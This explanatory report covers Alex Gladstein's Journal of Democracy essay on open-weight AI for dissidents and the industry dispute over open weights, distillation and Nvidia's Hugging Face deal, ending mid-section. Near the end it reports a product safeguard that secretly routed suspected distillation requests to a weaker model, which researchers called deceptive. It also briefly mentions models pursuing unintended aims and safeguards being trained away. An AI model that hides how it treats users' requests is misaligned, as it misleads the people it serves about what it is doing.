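# The Journal of Democracy essay "Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom" and the dispute over its claims

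## The essay, its author and what "open-weight" means

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) is an essay by Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), a New York nonprofit that supports dissidents living under authoritarian governments. The *Journal of Democracy*, a quarterly on how democracies arise and fail, published it around 1 December 2026 as an "online exclusive" dated November. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify. Gladstein argues that only such models let dissidents, journalists and election monitors use AI without exposing their work to a hostile government. Gladstein also accuses the leading American AI companies and US officials of opposing models that would move power from corporations to the public.

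Only the first part of the essay was found for this report. That part ends soon after Gladstein asks which AI tools are safe for dissidents, so most of his answer is missing here.

### Gladstein and the Human Rights Foundation

Gladstein is HRF's longtime chief strategy officer, and HRF funds and promotes the kind of software he recommends. In an earlier piece for the same journal, *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), he writes that until January 2026 HRF's AI programme mostly investigated how dictators used the technology, while also funding people who built open-source AI tools for activists. He says the programme then turned to teaching activists to use AI themselves, partly through an "Agent Camp" set up with a company called Finite.

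HRF's and Gladstein's support for Bitcoin also bears on the argument. HRF has financed Bitcoin developers through a dedicated fund since 2020, and Gladstein wrote *Check Your Financial Privilege* (2022), a book about what Bitcoin can do for people whose governments control or debase their money. HRF has now started to bring the two causes together, and demonstrated AI coding tools to thousands of people at the 2026 Bitcoin Conference in Las Vegas. The arguments for both hold that a dissident should be able to run the software herself, without a bank or company that can cut her off or report on her. Someone who has argued this about money for years will naturally argue it about AI. Readers can expect Gladstein to choose evidence as an advocate would, though he has also watched dozens of activists work with these AI tools.

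### Weights, inference and where the prompt goes

Gladstein opens the essay with a dissident, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, working alone at her laptop late at night. She has to plan a protest for the next day and can finish before dawn only with the help of AI. Her case is enough to explain most of the terms used in the dispute.

Suppose she types a prompt asking for a march route that avoids police stations. A language model converts the prompt into numbers, then repeatedly multiplies and adds them using its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The result is a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the plan is complete. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. Training happens earlier and takes far more computation. The developer adjusts the weights over an enormous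 quantity of text until the model's predictions are good. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the weights capture what the model has learned and define how it behaves.

Running a model requires the weights, a program that does the arithmetic and a computer with enough memory. It doesn't require an internet connection or help from the developer. It therefore matters to the dissident who holds the weights and whose computer does the calculation.

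With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the developer keeps the weights, and a user's prompt has to travel to servers the developer controls or authorises. Encryption hides the prompt from the user's internet provider on the way, but the server ordinarily decrypts it in order to answer, and the company can then read it. The company can also refuse the request or close the user's account.

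The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights as files. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some of these models need specialised hardware while others are small enough for a personal device. If the model is small, the dissident can use it as a local model, which means downloading it once, disconnecting her laptop from the network and planning offline. If it is large, she will probably have to use a hosted open-weight model, which a provider runs on its own servers. For example, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, many times the memory of an ordinary laptop.

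| | Who can obtain the weights | Where inference runs | Where her prompt goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The developer and those it authorises | Servers the developer controls or authorises | To those servers |
| Hosted open-weight model | Anyone | The provider's servers | To the provider |
| Local model | Anyone | Her own laptop or phone | Nowhere |

Gladstein writes that people can run open-weight models on a local machine "with full privacy". That privacy depends on running the model locally. Publishing the weights makes this possible, but does not by itself protect the privacy of a dissident who sends her prompts to the same model on somebody else's server. Some providers offer technical protections for hosted use, and a large part of the dispute over privacy is about how far those protections can be trusted.

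### Agents

So far the model only writes text. Gladstein wants it to do more for her, such as sending the plan to volunteers and building a web page for the protest. That takes an agent, which is software that lets a model carry out tasks by using files, programs and the web. The agent gives the model a task and a list of available tools, and the model replies with an action, such as opening the file of contacts. The agent carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next prompt. This repeats until the task is done.

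Gladstein's July essay dates the breakthrough for activists to late January 2026, when OpenClaw, an agent program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, suddenly became popular. Anyone can inspect and change OpenClaw's code, but the model it uses may be open-weight or closed. Gladstein compares the program to an exoskeleton and the model to the brain inside, and lists Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as possible brains. Even if the dissident runs the agent on her own laptop, connecting it to a closed model may send her list of volunteers to a company's servers along with her question, because whatever the agent reads for a task can end up in a prompt.

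Agents also require a more capable model than conversation does. Gladstein concedes that the models that fit on a phone are too weak to run the agents activists need, and he describes local AI in general as being at an early stage. By his own account, the scene in which the dissident downloads a personal assistant to a laptop and no longer worries about leaks is closer to a goal than to common practice.

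### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

Writers often use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably. Gladstein calls the small phone models "open-source", though he writes of open weights elsewhere in the essay. People largely agree that open-source software has public source code and a licence that lets anyone change it and pass it on. An AI model has more parts, including weights, training data and code. Özcan and colleagues note that developers often describe a release as open when they have published only the weights.

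With the weights alone, the dissident can run the model, test its answers and have somebody fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change how it responds. But without the training data and code, outsiders cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it. If the model gives an evasive account of a past crackdown in her country, she can notice this, and a skilled friend might be able to correct it by fine-tuning the model, though neither of them can check whether the developer filtered the training text or trained the model to avoid the subject. This matters somewhat in practice, since most of the capable open-weight models come from China.

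James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), distinguishes open weights from open models in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). Landay welcomes open weights and agrees that they let people keep their data out of a company's hands, but calls them "open distribution." The institute's standard for an open model is the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires developers to release their code, their tools, and the training data, or at least a description of the data detailed enough for outsiders to audit. Landay says almost no American or Chinese lab comes close to meeting it.

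None of this refutes Gladstein, because he praises models that are "downloadable, testable, and modifiable", and open weights are enough for all three. But a dissident who uses an open-weight model can keep her prompts to herself and still have no way to learn how the model was trained.

Throughout the dispute, it matters that nobody can recall published weights once people have copied them. This protects the dissident, because neither the developer nor her government can switch off the copy on her laptop. Özcan and colleagues treat the same fact as the central risk, because a developer cannot withdraw a model it discovers is dangerous, and users can train away its safeguards. Licences offer little help. The three researchers cite Meta's open-weight models, which people in China allegedly used for military purposes although Meta's terms forbade it.

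### Jensen Huang's departure and return

Gladstein ties the essay to an upheaval at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board, effective immediately. Chief financial officer Colette Kress became interim chief executive. On 17 November, when Nvidia reported its quarterly results, the board ruled out Huang's return, according to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 23 November the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia said in a statement that day that talks with Huang had satisfied the board about his candour, and that after hearing from senior US officials it was confident his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating, following reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang.

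The press mostly covered the affair as a story about Nvidia and China. Gladstein thinks it overlooked the stakes for open weights, which in his words "almost lost their loudest champion". He credits Huang with promoting the industry letter of July 2026, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, with pushing the company to release its own downloadable models, and with the purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models.

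Two days after the resignation, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also expressed alarm, calling it a major setback for open models in the United States and predicting that much of Nvidia's funding for them would dry up. But Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, also explains why Nvidia has reason to back open models whoever runs it. If a handful of large companies dominate AI, they will be able to design their own chips and cut into Nvidia's profits. Open models help keep the market from narrowing to those few customers. Huang therefore has a commercial motive for supporting Gladstein's cause that has little to do with human rights. His support is no less useful to activists, but the motive suggests it will last only as long as it suits the chip business.

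Nvidia's stated policy did not change while Huang was away. IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report based on TechCrunch's coverage, says Kress told analysts on the results call that the company remained committed to open models and still planned to expand Hugging Face. Kress also described Nemotron, Nvidia's own family of open-weight models, as the most widely used American open model on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' prompts to many hosted models. Eleven days was too short a time to show whether the funding would have continued.

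### Who owns Hugging Face

Nvidia has not yet acquired Hugging Face, although Gladstein writes that Huang "led NVIDIA to acquire" it. Huang (2026) announced an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion on 3 September 2026, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The deal still needs regulatory clearance, and the two companies hope to complete it in the first half of 2027. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the turmoil at Nvidia had not derailed the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

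The error is small, but Hugging Face matters to the argument because the dissident would very likely get her weights there. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. Gladstein names it when he says that no one can stop a person from downloading a local model. Huang has promised that the platform will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to use it.

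The US Justice Department is examining how the purchase would affect competition. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that officials want to know whether it would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. Huang says Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face. If the deal closes, Nvidia will own the main download site, supply more of its contents than anyone else and sell many of the chips that run them. That conflicts with the movement's aim of taking power away from corporations. A dissident who already has a model on her laptop would keep it under any owner, but the next one would depend on Nvidia keeping its promise or on somebody else hosting a copy.

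## The essay's argument for open weights

Gladstein writes as a campaigner and doesn't set out his reasoning step by step. Most of it is in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, and his essay of July 2026, *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, supplies some of the missing parts. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Activists need AI, because the governments they face already use it.
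2. A company that runs a closed model can read its users' prompts, so a government can get them by legal request or through a rogue employee or a spy.
3. Closed services usually want a card from a trustworthy bank, which shuts out billions of people.
4. Anyone can run an open-weight model privately, and nobody can withhold it from them.
5. Open-weight models are good enough for the work activists do.
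6. Activists have no other safe way to use AI.

He concludes that human rights, journalism and democracy would all suffer "a catastrophe" if open weights died out.

### Why activists would need AI

Gladstein says nobody can fight a computerised tyrant with a typewriter. But if the police identify marchers with facial recognition, a language model won't necessarily help the marchers, and a mask may help them more.

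The July essay has a better reason, which would hold even if the government used no AI. Rulers already employ PR companies, design agencies, bankers and investigators, which dissident groups typically lack. An AI agent that can do some of this work therefore adds much more to a dissident's power than to a ruler's. Gladstein made the same point in an interview that HRF publicised in *HRF’s Alex Gladstein Discusses AI and the Future of Human Rights* (2026), citing Vladimir Putin as someone who already has all the staff he wants.

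In his most detailed example, he imagines giving a pro-democracy organisation in Turkey with twenty employees an "organizational brain", an idea he credits to Jack Dorsey's company Block. The system takes in transcripts of staff meetings, weekly updates, Slack channels and email, and drafts a donor report in minutes when the director asks for one. The example also shows why privacy matters so much to him. The system is useful because it holds nearly everything the organisation knows, but police would look for the same information in a raid.

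People outside HRF agree that activists should take up AI. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) reports on a December 2025 workshop of scholars, organisers and technologists at the Harvard Kennedy School. Most participants thought that rejecting AI outright would put movements at a serious disadvantage, since their opponents already use it. They also wanted people to stay in charge of strategy. The report warns activists against letting AI agents quickly write campaign plans, because even a well-trained model may lack information about local circumstances, and a bad decision can endanger lives. Gladstein's opening scene, in which a dissident plans the next day's protest alone with an AI, comes close to what the report warns against. Using AI for the announcement and translations would fit the report's advice better.

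### "The only way" or an important way

Gladstein writes that open weights are "the only way" a dissident can use AI without leaking information to the regime. This is a strong claim, and much more has to be true for it to hold than for the weaker claim that open weights are an important way.

| Premise | For "the only safe way" | For "an important way" |
|---|---|---|
| Activists need AI | Needed | Enough that AI helps them |
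| Governments can get prompts sent to closed models | Must hold for every closed service, whatever precautions the user takes | Must hold often enough to matter |
| Closed services require a bank card | Not needed, since it concerns access and not safety | Helps, but not needed |
| People can run open-weight models privately | Must hold for the models activists actually use | Must hold for some useful models |
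| Open-weight models are good enough | Needed for all the work in question | Needed for some of it |
| Activists have no other safe way | Needed | Not needed |

HRF's own advice doesn't fit the strong claim very well. The toolkit in HRF's *AI for Individual Rights* recommends PayPerQ, a proxy service that passes questions to closed models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. PayPerQ requires no account and accepts bitcoin, so users don't need a bank card or have to identify themselves. The AI company still receives the text, so a prompt that lists a protest's organisers exposes them even if the sender is anonymous. But much of an activist's work contains no secrets, and she could reasonably use a closed model through a proxy to translate a speech she is about to publish.

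Private inference means running a model on a server so that the provider cannot read the prompt, usually with protected hardware. Since May 2026, the system that HRF and Finite offer activists has let them choose between a leading closed model, whose developer can read everything they type, and a "private" model on protected hardware. The July essay accepts private inference as second best, saying that open-weight models must become the standard "or at least become accessible at scale in confidential computing environments".

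This still counts in favour of open weights, because an independent host needs a copy of the weights to run the model. But it means the dissident doesn't have to run everything on her own laptop, and the developer of a closed model could also use protected hardware. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is designed to process users' requests on servers without exposing their data, and HRF welcomed its expansion in *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #10* (2026). If the developers of the leading closed models all did this, and the protection worked, the strong claim would be false. The weaker claim would still hold, since a dissident might still prefer not to depend on a company.

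Gladstein's dissident uses a personal assistant to plan a protest "with no fear of any information being leaked", but his own organisation's toolkit advises people not to do this yet. It states that "Agents are not privacy tools" and tells users to give personal agents, even the open-source ones it recommends, no private files, passwords or other sensitive information. It also advises running them, if possible, on an old laptop that contains no such information. For sensitive programming work, however, the toolkit suggests a coding agent connected to a local or private model.

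His conclusion about a catastrophe is also hard to reconcile with two of his premises. If nobody can withhold an open-weight model, activists would keep the ones they already have, so the "death of open weights" must mean that companies stop releasing new ones. And if, as he wrote in July, the latest open-weight models are all any activist needs, then an activist who keeps a copy should be fine, at least for a while. The loss would grow as governments moved on to better AI. So the argument works better as a warning about the next several years than about a sudden disaster, and it depends on newer models giving governments an advantage that today's open models can't match.

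### OpenClaw's part in the story

Gladstein calls the arrival of the agent program OpenClaw the "Rubicon moment" for dissidents. He says agents let them create complex products in minutes or hours instead of weeks or months, and for $10 or $100 instead of $10,000 or $100,000. He gives no worked example of these savings.

OpenClaw began as a personal tool, not one for activists. According to the AFP report *OpenClaw's AI agent does everything, even social media* (Pigman, 2026), Peter Steinberger built it in November 2025 to organise his own digital life. He first called it Clawdbot, but changed the name after Anthropic objected that it was too close to Claude. Pigman also describes cybersecurity experts as terrified by it.

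An agent needs access to accounts and files to run errands, and many early users set theirs up carelessly. Harvard D3, a Harvard institute that studies digital technology in business, cites a count by the company SecurityScorecard of more than 135,000 exposed OpenClaw installations that were leaking login credentials. It also cites a February 2026 study by Koi Security, which found that 12% of the add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace were malicious. That month, *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #7* (2026) passed on a similar warning not to connect OpenClaw to a personal computer or email. The risk is greater for dissidents than for most people, because a leaked password could expose everyone they work with.

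The same newsletter also complicates the case for open weights, because it credits two closed models with almost exactly the gain that Gladstein credits to agents in July. HRF reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had just released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and said that as a result a human-rights defender who can't code could build a secure communications app in hours rather than months. HRF advised activists to weigh the loss of privacy, and added that "the capability leap is real".

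Some of the early evidence that AI helps activists may therefore be about closed models. Open-weight models have improved a good deal since, and Gladstein argued in July that the newest frontier models don't make agents much better. Still, an activist who built a website with Claude has shown that AI is useful to activists, but not that an open-weight model would have been able to build it.

### Agent Camp and what the activists built

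Agent Camp is a three-day, in-person training course. Eight activists attended one in San Diego in May 2026, according to HRF's *Announcing the Winners of AI Hack for Freedom II* (2026). They learned to run coding agents and personal agents on a system that Finite based on Hermes, an open-source agent program similar to OpenClaw. They then flew to Nashville for a weekend hackathon, where each led a team of software developers.

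Among the activists HRF has worked with over the past year, Gladstein names Srdja Popovic of Serbia, Roya Mahboob of Afghanistan and Leopoldo López of Venezuela, and writes that he has watched them "dramatically scale their work". He also lists kinds of software that activists created by "simply talking to their agents": online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, safer tools for organising protests, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. The essay doesn't tie any of these to a particular activist, but HRF's hackathon announcements describe specific projects. They cover the top three from the May event and the top three from the first hackathon, which is the subject of *Announcing the AI Hack for Freedom Hackathon Winners* (2026).

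| Tool | Activist | Purpose | Results reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathos, later Agora | Leopoldo López, Venezuela | Local news feeds, donations and offline messaging for activists | Over 100 users within a day; some people earned bitcoin for sharing images of political prisoners |
| Stringer Safety | Anjan Sundaram, journalist | Shares a reporter's location and sends an alarm to trusted contacts | None |
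| Corruption Disrespector | Anna Chekhovich, Russia | Finds hidden links between people and companies in large sets of documents | None |
| Tarkus | Jhanisse Vaca-Daza, Bolivia | Helps trainers teach nonviolent resistance | None |
| Zuka | Anaïse Kanimba, Rwanda | Lets people publish videos behind an AI-generated face and voice | Working prototype |
| Roshan | Roya Mahboob, Afghanistan | Tutors girls whose government keeps them out of school | Still in testing |

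The first hackathon took place in mid-January, shortly before OpenClaw became popular. HRF says the activists could only guide the developers at that event, but did quite a bit of the coding themselves in May. This is the closest HRF's material comes to comparing activists before and after the new agents, but the comparison is loose because the people and projects were different and professional programmers were present at both events.

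Derek Ross of Soapbox, a group that builds open-source social software, worked on two of the tools and has written about both. In *Building Agora*, he writes that López arrived with problems to solve, such as Venezuela's ban on X and the freezing of activists' bank accounts. Four Soapbox developers and two outside collaborators then built the app over a weekend. HRF says it took 28 hours, while Ross says 48. In *Building Zuka*, he describes a team of four, Kanimba and three technical people, who started from a kit of ready-made components. AI no doubt made all this faster, but "simply talking to their agents" isn't a good description of how either tool was built.

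HRF's AI Lounge at the Oslo Freedom Forum in June fits that description better. Participants used agents to build more than 100 websites in two days, some of them documenting protests in Cuba and abuses in Belarus, according to HRF's newsletter. Agora has also lasted beyond its first weekend. The World Liberty Congress, an alliance against autocracy that López co-founded, launched it in Oslo as a fundraising platform, according to the announcement *World Liberty Congress Launches Agora at Oslo Freedom Forum* (Fain, 2026).

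Agora and Stringer Safety use Maple AI, a service that runs open-weight models on protected servers, which is decent evidence that hosted open-weight models are useful to activists. Zuka pays for its AI in bitcoin through PayPerQ, which offers both closed and open models. Roshan works offline, but HRF attributes this to preloaded learning materials and doesn't mention a local model. None of the six tools is clear evidence for the scenario that opens Gladstein's essay, in which the model runs on the dissident's own machine.

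The best example of that comes from outside HRF. Freiberger's *Activists Build Their Own AI* describes Outcry, a desktop app by Occupy Wall Street co-founder Micah White. It takes up about 3 gigabytes and answers questions about organising without sending anything to a server. Outcry works as a mentor, which is much easier for a small model than carrying out tasks across someone's files and accounts.

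### What kind of evidence this is

Nearly everything known about these projects comes from people who ran them, built them or won prizes for them. Ross supplies useful detail, but his teams took second place at both hackathons, which HRF sponsored. The accounts are still good evidence that activists and developers can now produce working software very quickly, because the software exists and people can try it. They are much weaker evidence that the software helps anyone resist a government.

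Finding out whether AI helped the activists would require following them for longer, preferably alongside similar groups that didn't use it. Such a study could check whether Agora's users raised more money or reached more people during a blackout, and whether anyone was arrested because of something an agent leaked. HRF's figures are counts of websites, tools and early users, and failed projects are unlikely to appear in a press release.

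Chenoweth and colleagues see the same gap across the whole field and say activists need rigorous evaluations of whether AI tools help movements reach their goals. A working group that came out of their workshop intended to run one in the autumn and winter of 2026. They also worry that activists will adopt impressive tools that don't address their real problems, and that new organisers won't learn routine work if software does it. Vaca-Daza took part in the workshop, so it wasn't entirely separate from HRF's circle. CANVAS, the training organisation that Popovic co-founded, has its own AI programme for activists. CANVAS's *Activist Intelligence* says the programme covers the risks of AI as well as its uses.

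The premise that activists need AI currently rests on a plausible argument about staffing, broad agreement among people who work with movements, and several encouraging anecdotes. This is probably enough to justify training activists, but not to estimate how much they would lose if they had to use worse tools.

### Others who defend open models

Several people who share Gladstein's conclusion get there by a different route, and in some ways a sturdier one.

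Jay Stanley is a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which defends civil rights in the United States. Stanley (2025), in *Open vs. Closed*, asks who will control language models if they become as important as they seem likely to, and hardly relies on the privacy of prompts. When researchers publish their work, he argues, expertise spreads, more groups can build models, and no single company or country can easily dominate. Outsiders can also examine an open model for censorship, bias or hidden security traps, and try to repair it, whereas they can't attempt repairs on a closed model. Stanley's example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that refused to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The American company Perplexity fine-tuned a version of it to remove the censorship. Stanley admits that nobody knows how thorough such repairs are,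 and that they may fail if the developer left the censored material out of the training data.

If OpenAI and Anthropic moved all their models to protected hardware and it worked perfectly, Gladstein's argument from privacy would lose much of its force. Stanley's argument would be unaffected, because the companies would still control the models' output and outsiders would still be unable to change it. His argument also doesn't depend on whether a dissident can afford a powerful computer, since she benefits when a university or a rival company inspects the model for her. But Stanley needs more openness than Gladstein does, because the scrutiny he has in mind works best when developers publish their training data and code, and most developers of open-weight models don't.

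Access Now, an international digital rights group, also emphasizes control. In *Openness in AI development*, Giandana Gigena (2026) presents openness as a way to increase people's agency over AI and as a path to long-term independence. A related principle from the Harvard workshop is that movements should own or control their AI infrastructure as far as they can. Many activists there feared that the big technology companies would capture their movements.

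The security engineer Micah Lee is closer to Gladstein. Lee (2026), in *Just say no to OpenAI and Anthropic*, argues that ChatGPT and Claude will never be private, because their developers can look at whatever users type and share it with governments. Lee also objects that these companies act as gatekeepers, a point Gladstein's essay only touches on. Both block many hacking-related requests and give less restricted models to applicants they approve. Lee sees some merit in restricting powerful models, but thinks it undemocratic to let two chief executives decide who gets them. An activist might well run into this problem, since software for getting around censorship can look much like software for breaking into a network. With open weights, she can also move to another host if one turns her away.

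Lee is more flexible than Gladstein about where the model runs. Even the smaller of two models Lee recommends requires something like a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, so Lee also suggests Tinfoil, a company that offers private inference. Lee calls Tinfoil's protected hardware imperfect but far better than an ordinary host that can read everything. Lee is therefore content with the weaker claim, despite distrusting AI companies at least as much as Gladstein does. Lee also has a motive unrelated to safety, which is to avoid giving money to companies whose leaders Lee considers dangerous.

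Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* makes the most general version of the case, and probably the one closest to Gladstein's long campaign for Bitcoin. Coin Center, a Washington group that defends cryptocurrency, treats open AI, strong encryption and cryptocurrency as parts of one fight over whether people may lawfully use a technology that has no central company for the government to command. If every capable model is available only through such a company, any government with power over the company has power over the users, however good the company's intentions are.

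Coin Center grants that these technologies will inevitably empower criminals as well as dissidents. Gladstein's six premises concern what activists would lose without open weights and don't address this point. Someone could therefore accept all six and still favour restrictions, if criminals and repressive governments would lose more than activists would.

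## Where the AI companies stand on open weights

In the subtitle of *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein asks why the top AI companies are "trying to stop" a revolution that would empower the public. He doesn't name any companies in the passage where he makes this charge. He does write that more than 150 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed an industry letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google also signed it, which he doesn't mention there, but Anthropic did not. The companies differ enough that the charge has to be judged separately for each of them.

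### The letter of 24 July

The letter came out on a Friday, during an argument about Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the model had approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration was weighing action against Chinese labs. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning Washington about the risks of powerful open-weight models.

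Most of Nvidia's letter is about economics. The signatories recall the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose successors wrote the software that now runs most of the internet. They argue that American leadership in AI will depend less on having the single best model than on getting AI into factories, hospitals, farms and small businesses. With open weights, they say, a startup or university can build on an advanced model without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. They say open weights also make developers, cloud companies and chipmakers compete harder, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

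Hardly any of this concerns Gladstein's dissident. The signatories have in mind a business that worries about costs and lock-in, and they don't mention human rights, surveillance, or even China. The dissident also benefits from being free to run a model herself, but a company that signed to keep its AI costs down has not endorsed Gladstein's argument.

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a model once they publish it and can hardly trace modified versions. But they think prohibition is the wrong answer, arguing that outsiders can't see when a closed model fails and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

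Their requests to policymakers are fairly modest. They want more computing power for startups and researchers, and public investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They also ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and not to confuse ordinary distillation with misappropriation.

The letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing weights, and it takes no position on whether governments should test models before release. A company could sign it while keeping all its own models closed and lobbying for compulsory testing. A signature therefore shows little more than that a company opposes a ban, or wants people to think it does.

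The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Palantir, the French developer Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) put the list at more than 50 companies on 28 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. A later version of Nvidia's letter has about 270 names, including Amazon, SpaceX, OpenClaw and Atomic Chat, the app Gladstein mentions for running small models on a phone.

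OpenAI and Google may have signed partly to avoid embarrassment. Masnick (2026) writes in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that their absence quickly became the focus of coverage and led them to reconsider. Their actions before and after that weekend are better evidence of what they want than their signatures.

### What Amodei asked for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computation needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. But nearly everyone in the dispute is arguing about models that may have dangerous capabilities.

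Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He says this fear doesn't depend on whether the weights are public. The most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security ministry.

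He also worries that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they may pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may well add to these dangers, because guardrails are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw a published model. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using such models would not help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

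He asks for these measures instead:

- **Chips.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- **Distillation.** It should deter "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.
- **Testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

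Amodei says the testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree to it. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons at least, because China has its own interest in preventing them.

He agrees with much of the letter, including that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He rejects its claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He would rather settle such questions by testing than assume the answers.

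Gladstein and Amodei are closer than the charge suggests, since both fear governments that use AI to repress people. Gladstein wants dissidents to have better tools, while Amodei wants to keep those governments from getting the best ones. They conflict because the labs Amodei wants to slow down also make most of the capable open-weight models dissidents could download.

The letter's promoters also have interests at stake. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that Amodei wants to keep out of China and would lose business if Amodei's first measure succeeded. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) criticises both sides of the industry on these grounds.

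### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. For example, a developer that wants a small model to be good at planning events can send a large model a million questions about planning, save the answers and train the small model to produce similar ones. This takes far less computation than training a model to the same level from scratch.

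A developer that owns the teacher can train the student even better, because it can see the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next word. After "The march starts at", for example, the teacher might assign 60% to "noon", 30% to "ten" and 10% to everything else. The student can learn to match all these figures, whereas an ordinary page of text would show it only the word somebody wrote, such as "noon". Someone who pays for access to a closed model usually sees only the finished text.

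Meta matched probabilities in this way when it trained Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, on outputs from its larger Muse Spark. According to Verdict, Glimmer first learned from Spark's probabilities, then trained on longer tasks for agents, and finally went through another round of distillation along with other kinds of training. Meta owns both models, so this harmed nobody.

The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. Amodei sees this as a way around the chip controls, because a Chinese lab with too few chips to build a leading model from scratch can make up much of the difference by copying an American one. He thinks this can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. The letter's signatories see distillation mostly as a normal way to build and test models. Willison was surprised that they defended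 it at all.

The signatories accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a real concern and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with them. Amodei quotes that phrase and says he wants the same thing. But the signatories don't say which efforts are unlawful, and Amodei doesn't say how much copying counts as industrial-scale. They would probably disagree about which copying to allow, because many of the signatories use or build small models of the kind distillation produces, while Anthropic sells the outputs that others copy.

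Particular accusations are also hard to check. In June Anthropic told a Senate committee that the Chinese company Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it. In July people accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Masnick reports that several people he consulted didn't see how this was possible. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only on 9 June, and the model was then offline for nearly three weeks. This timing is a good reason to doubt the claim about Fable 5, but it is little help in judging whether Moonshot learned from earlier Claude models.

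Masnick also objects to calling distillation theft. In distillation, a student model compares its answers with a teacher model's and adjusts, which he considers a form of learning, much like reading. Other critics call Anthropic an awkward messenger because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. They have a point about consistency, but Amodei's argument doesn't depend on distillation being theft. If distillation lets a hostile government's suppliers get around the chip controls, it does so regardless of how Anthropic obtained its books.

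Anthropic has already tried to stop distillation through its own product. Fable 5 came with safeguards that passed risky requests to an older, weaker model. According to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), users got a notice of the switch when a request looked like hacking or dangerous biology, but not when it looked like distillation. AI researchers saw the hidden switch as deceptive and as an attempt to hamper open-source research. Anthropic apologised and made it visible on 11 June, two days after the release. The episode supports the worry that measures against distillation will catch legitimate researchers, because their questions can look a lot like a competitor's.

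### How companies could stop open models without a ban

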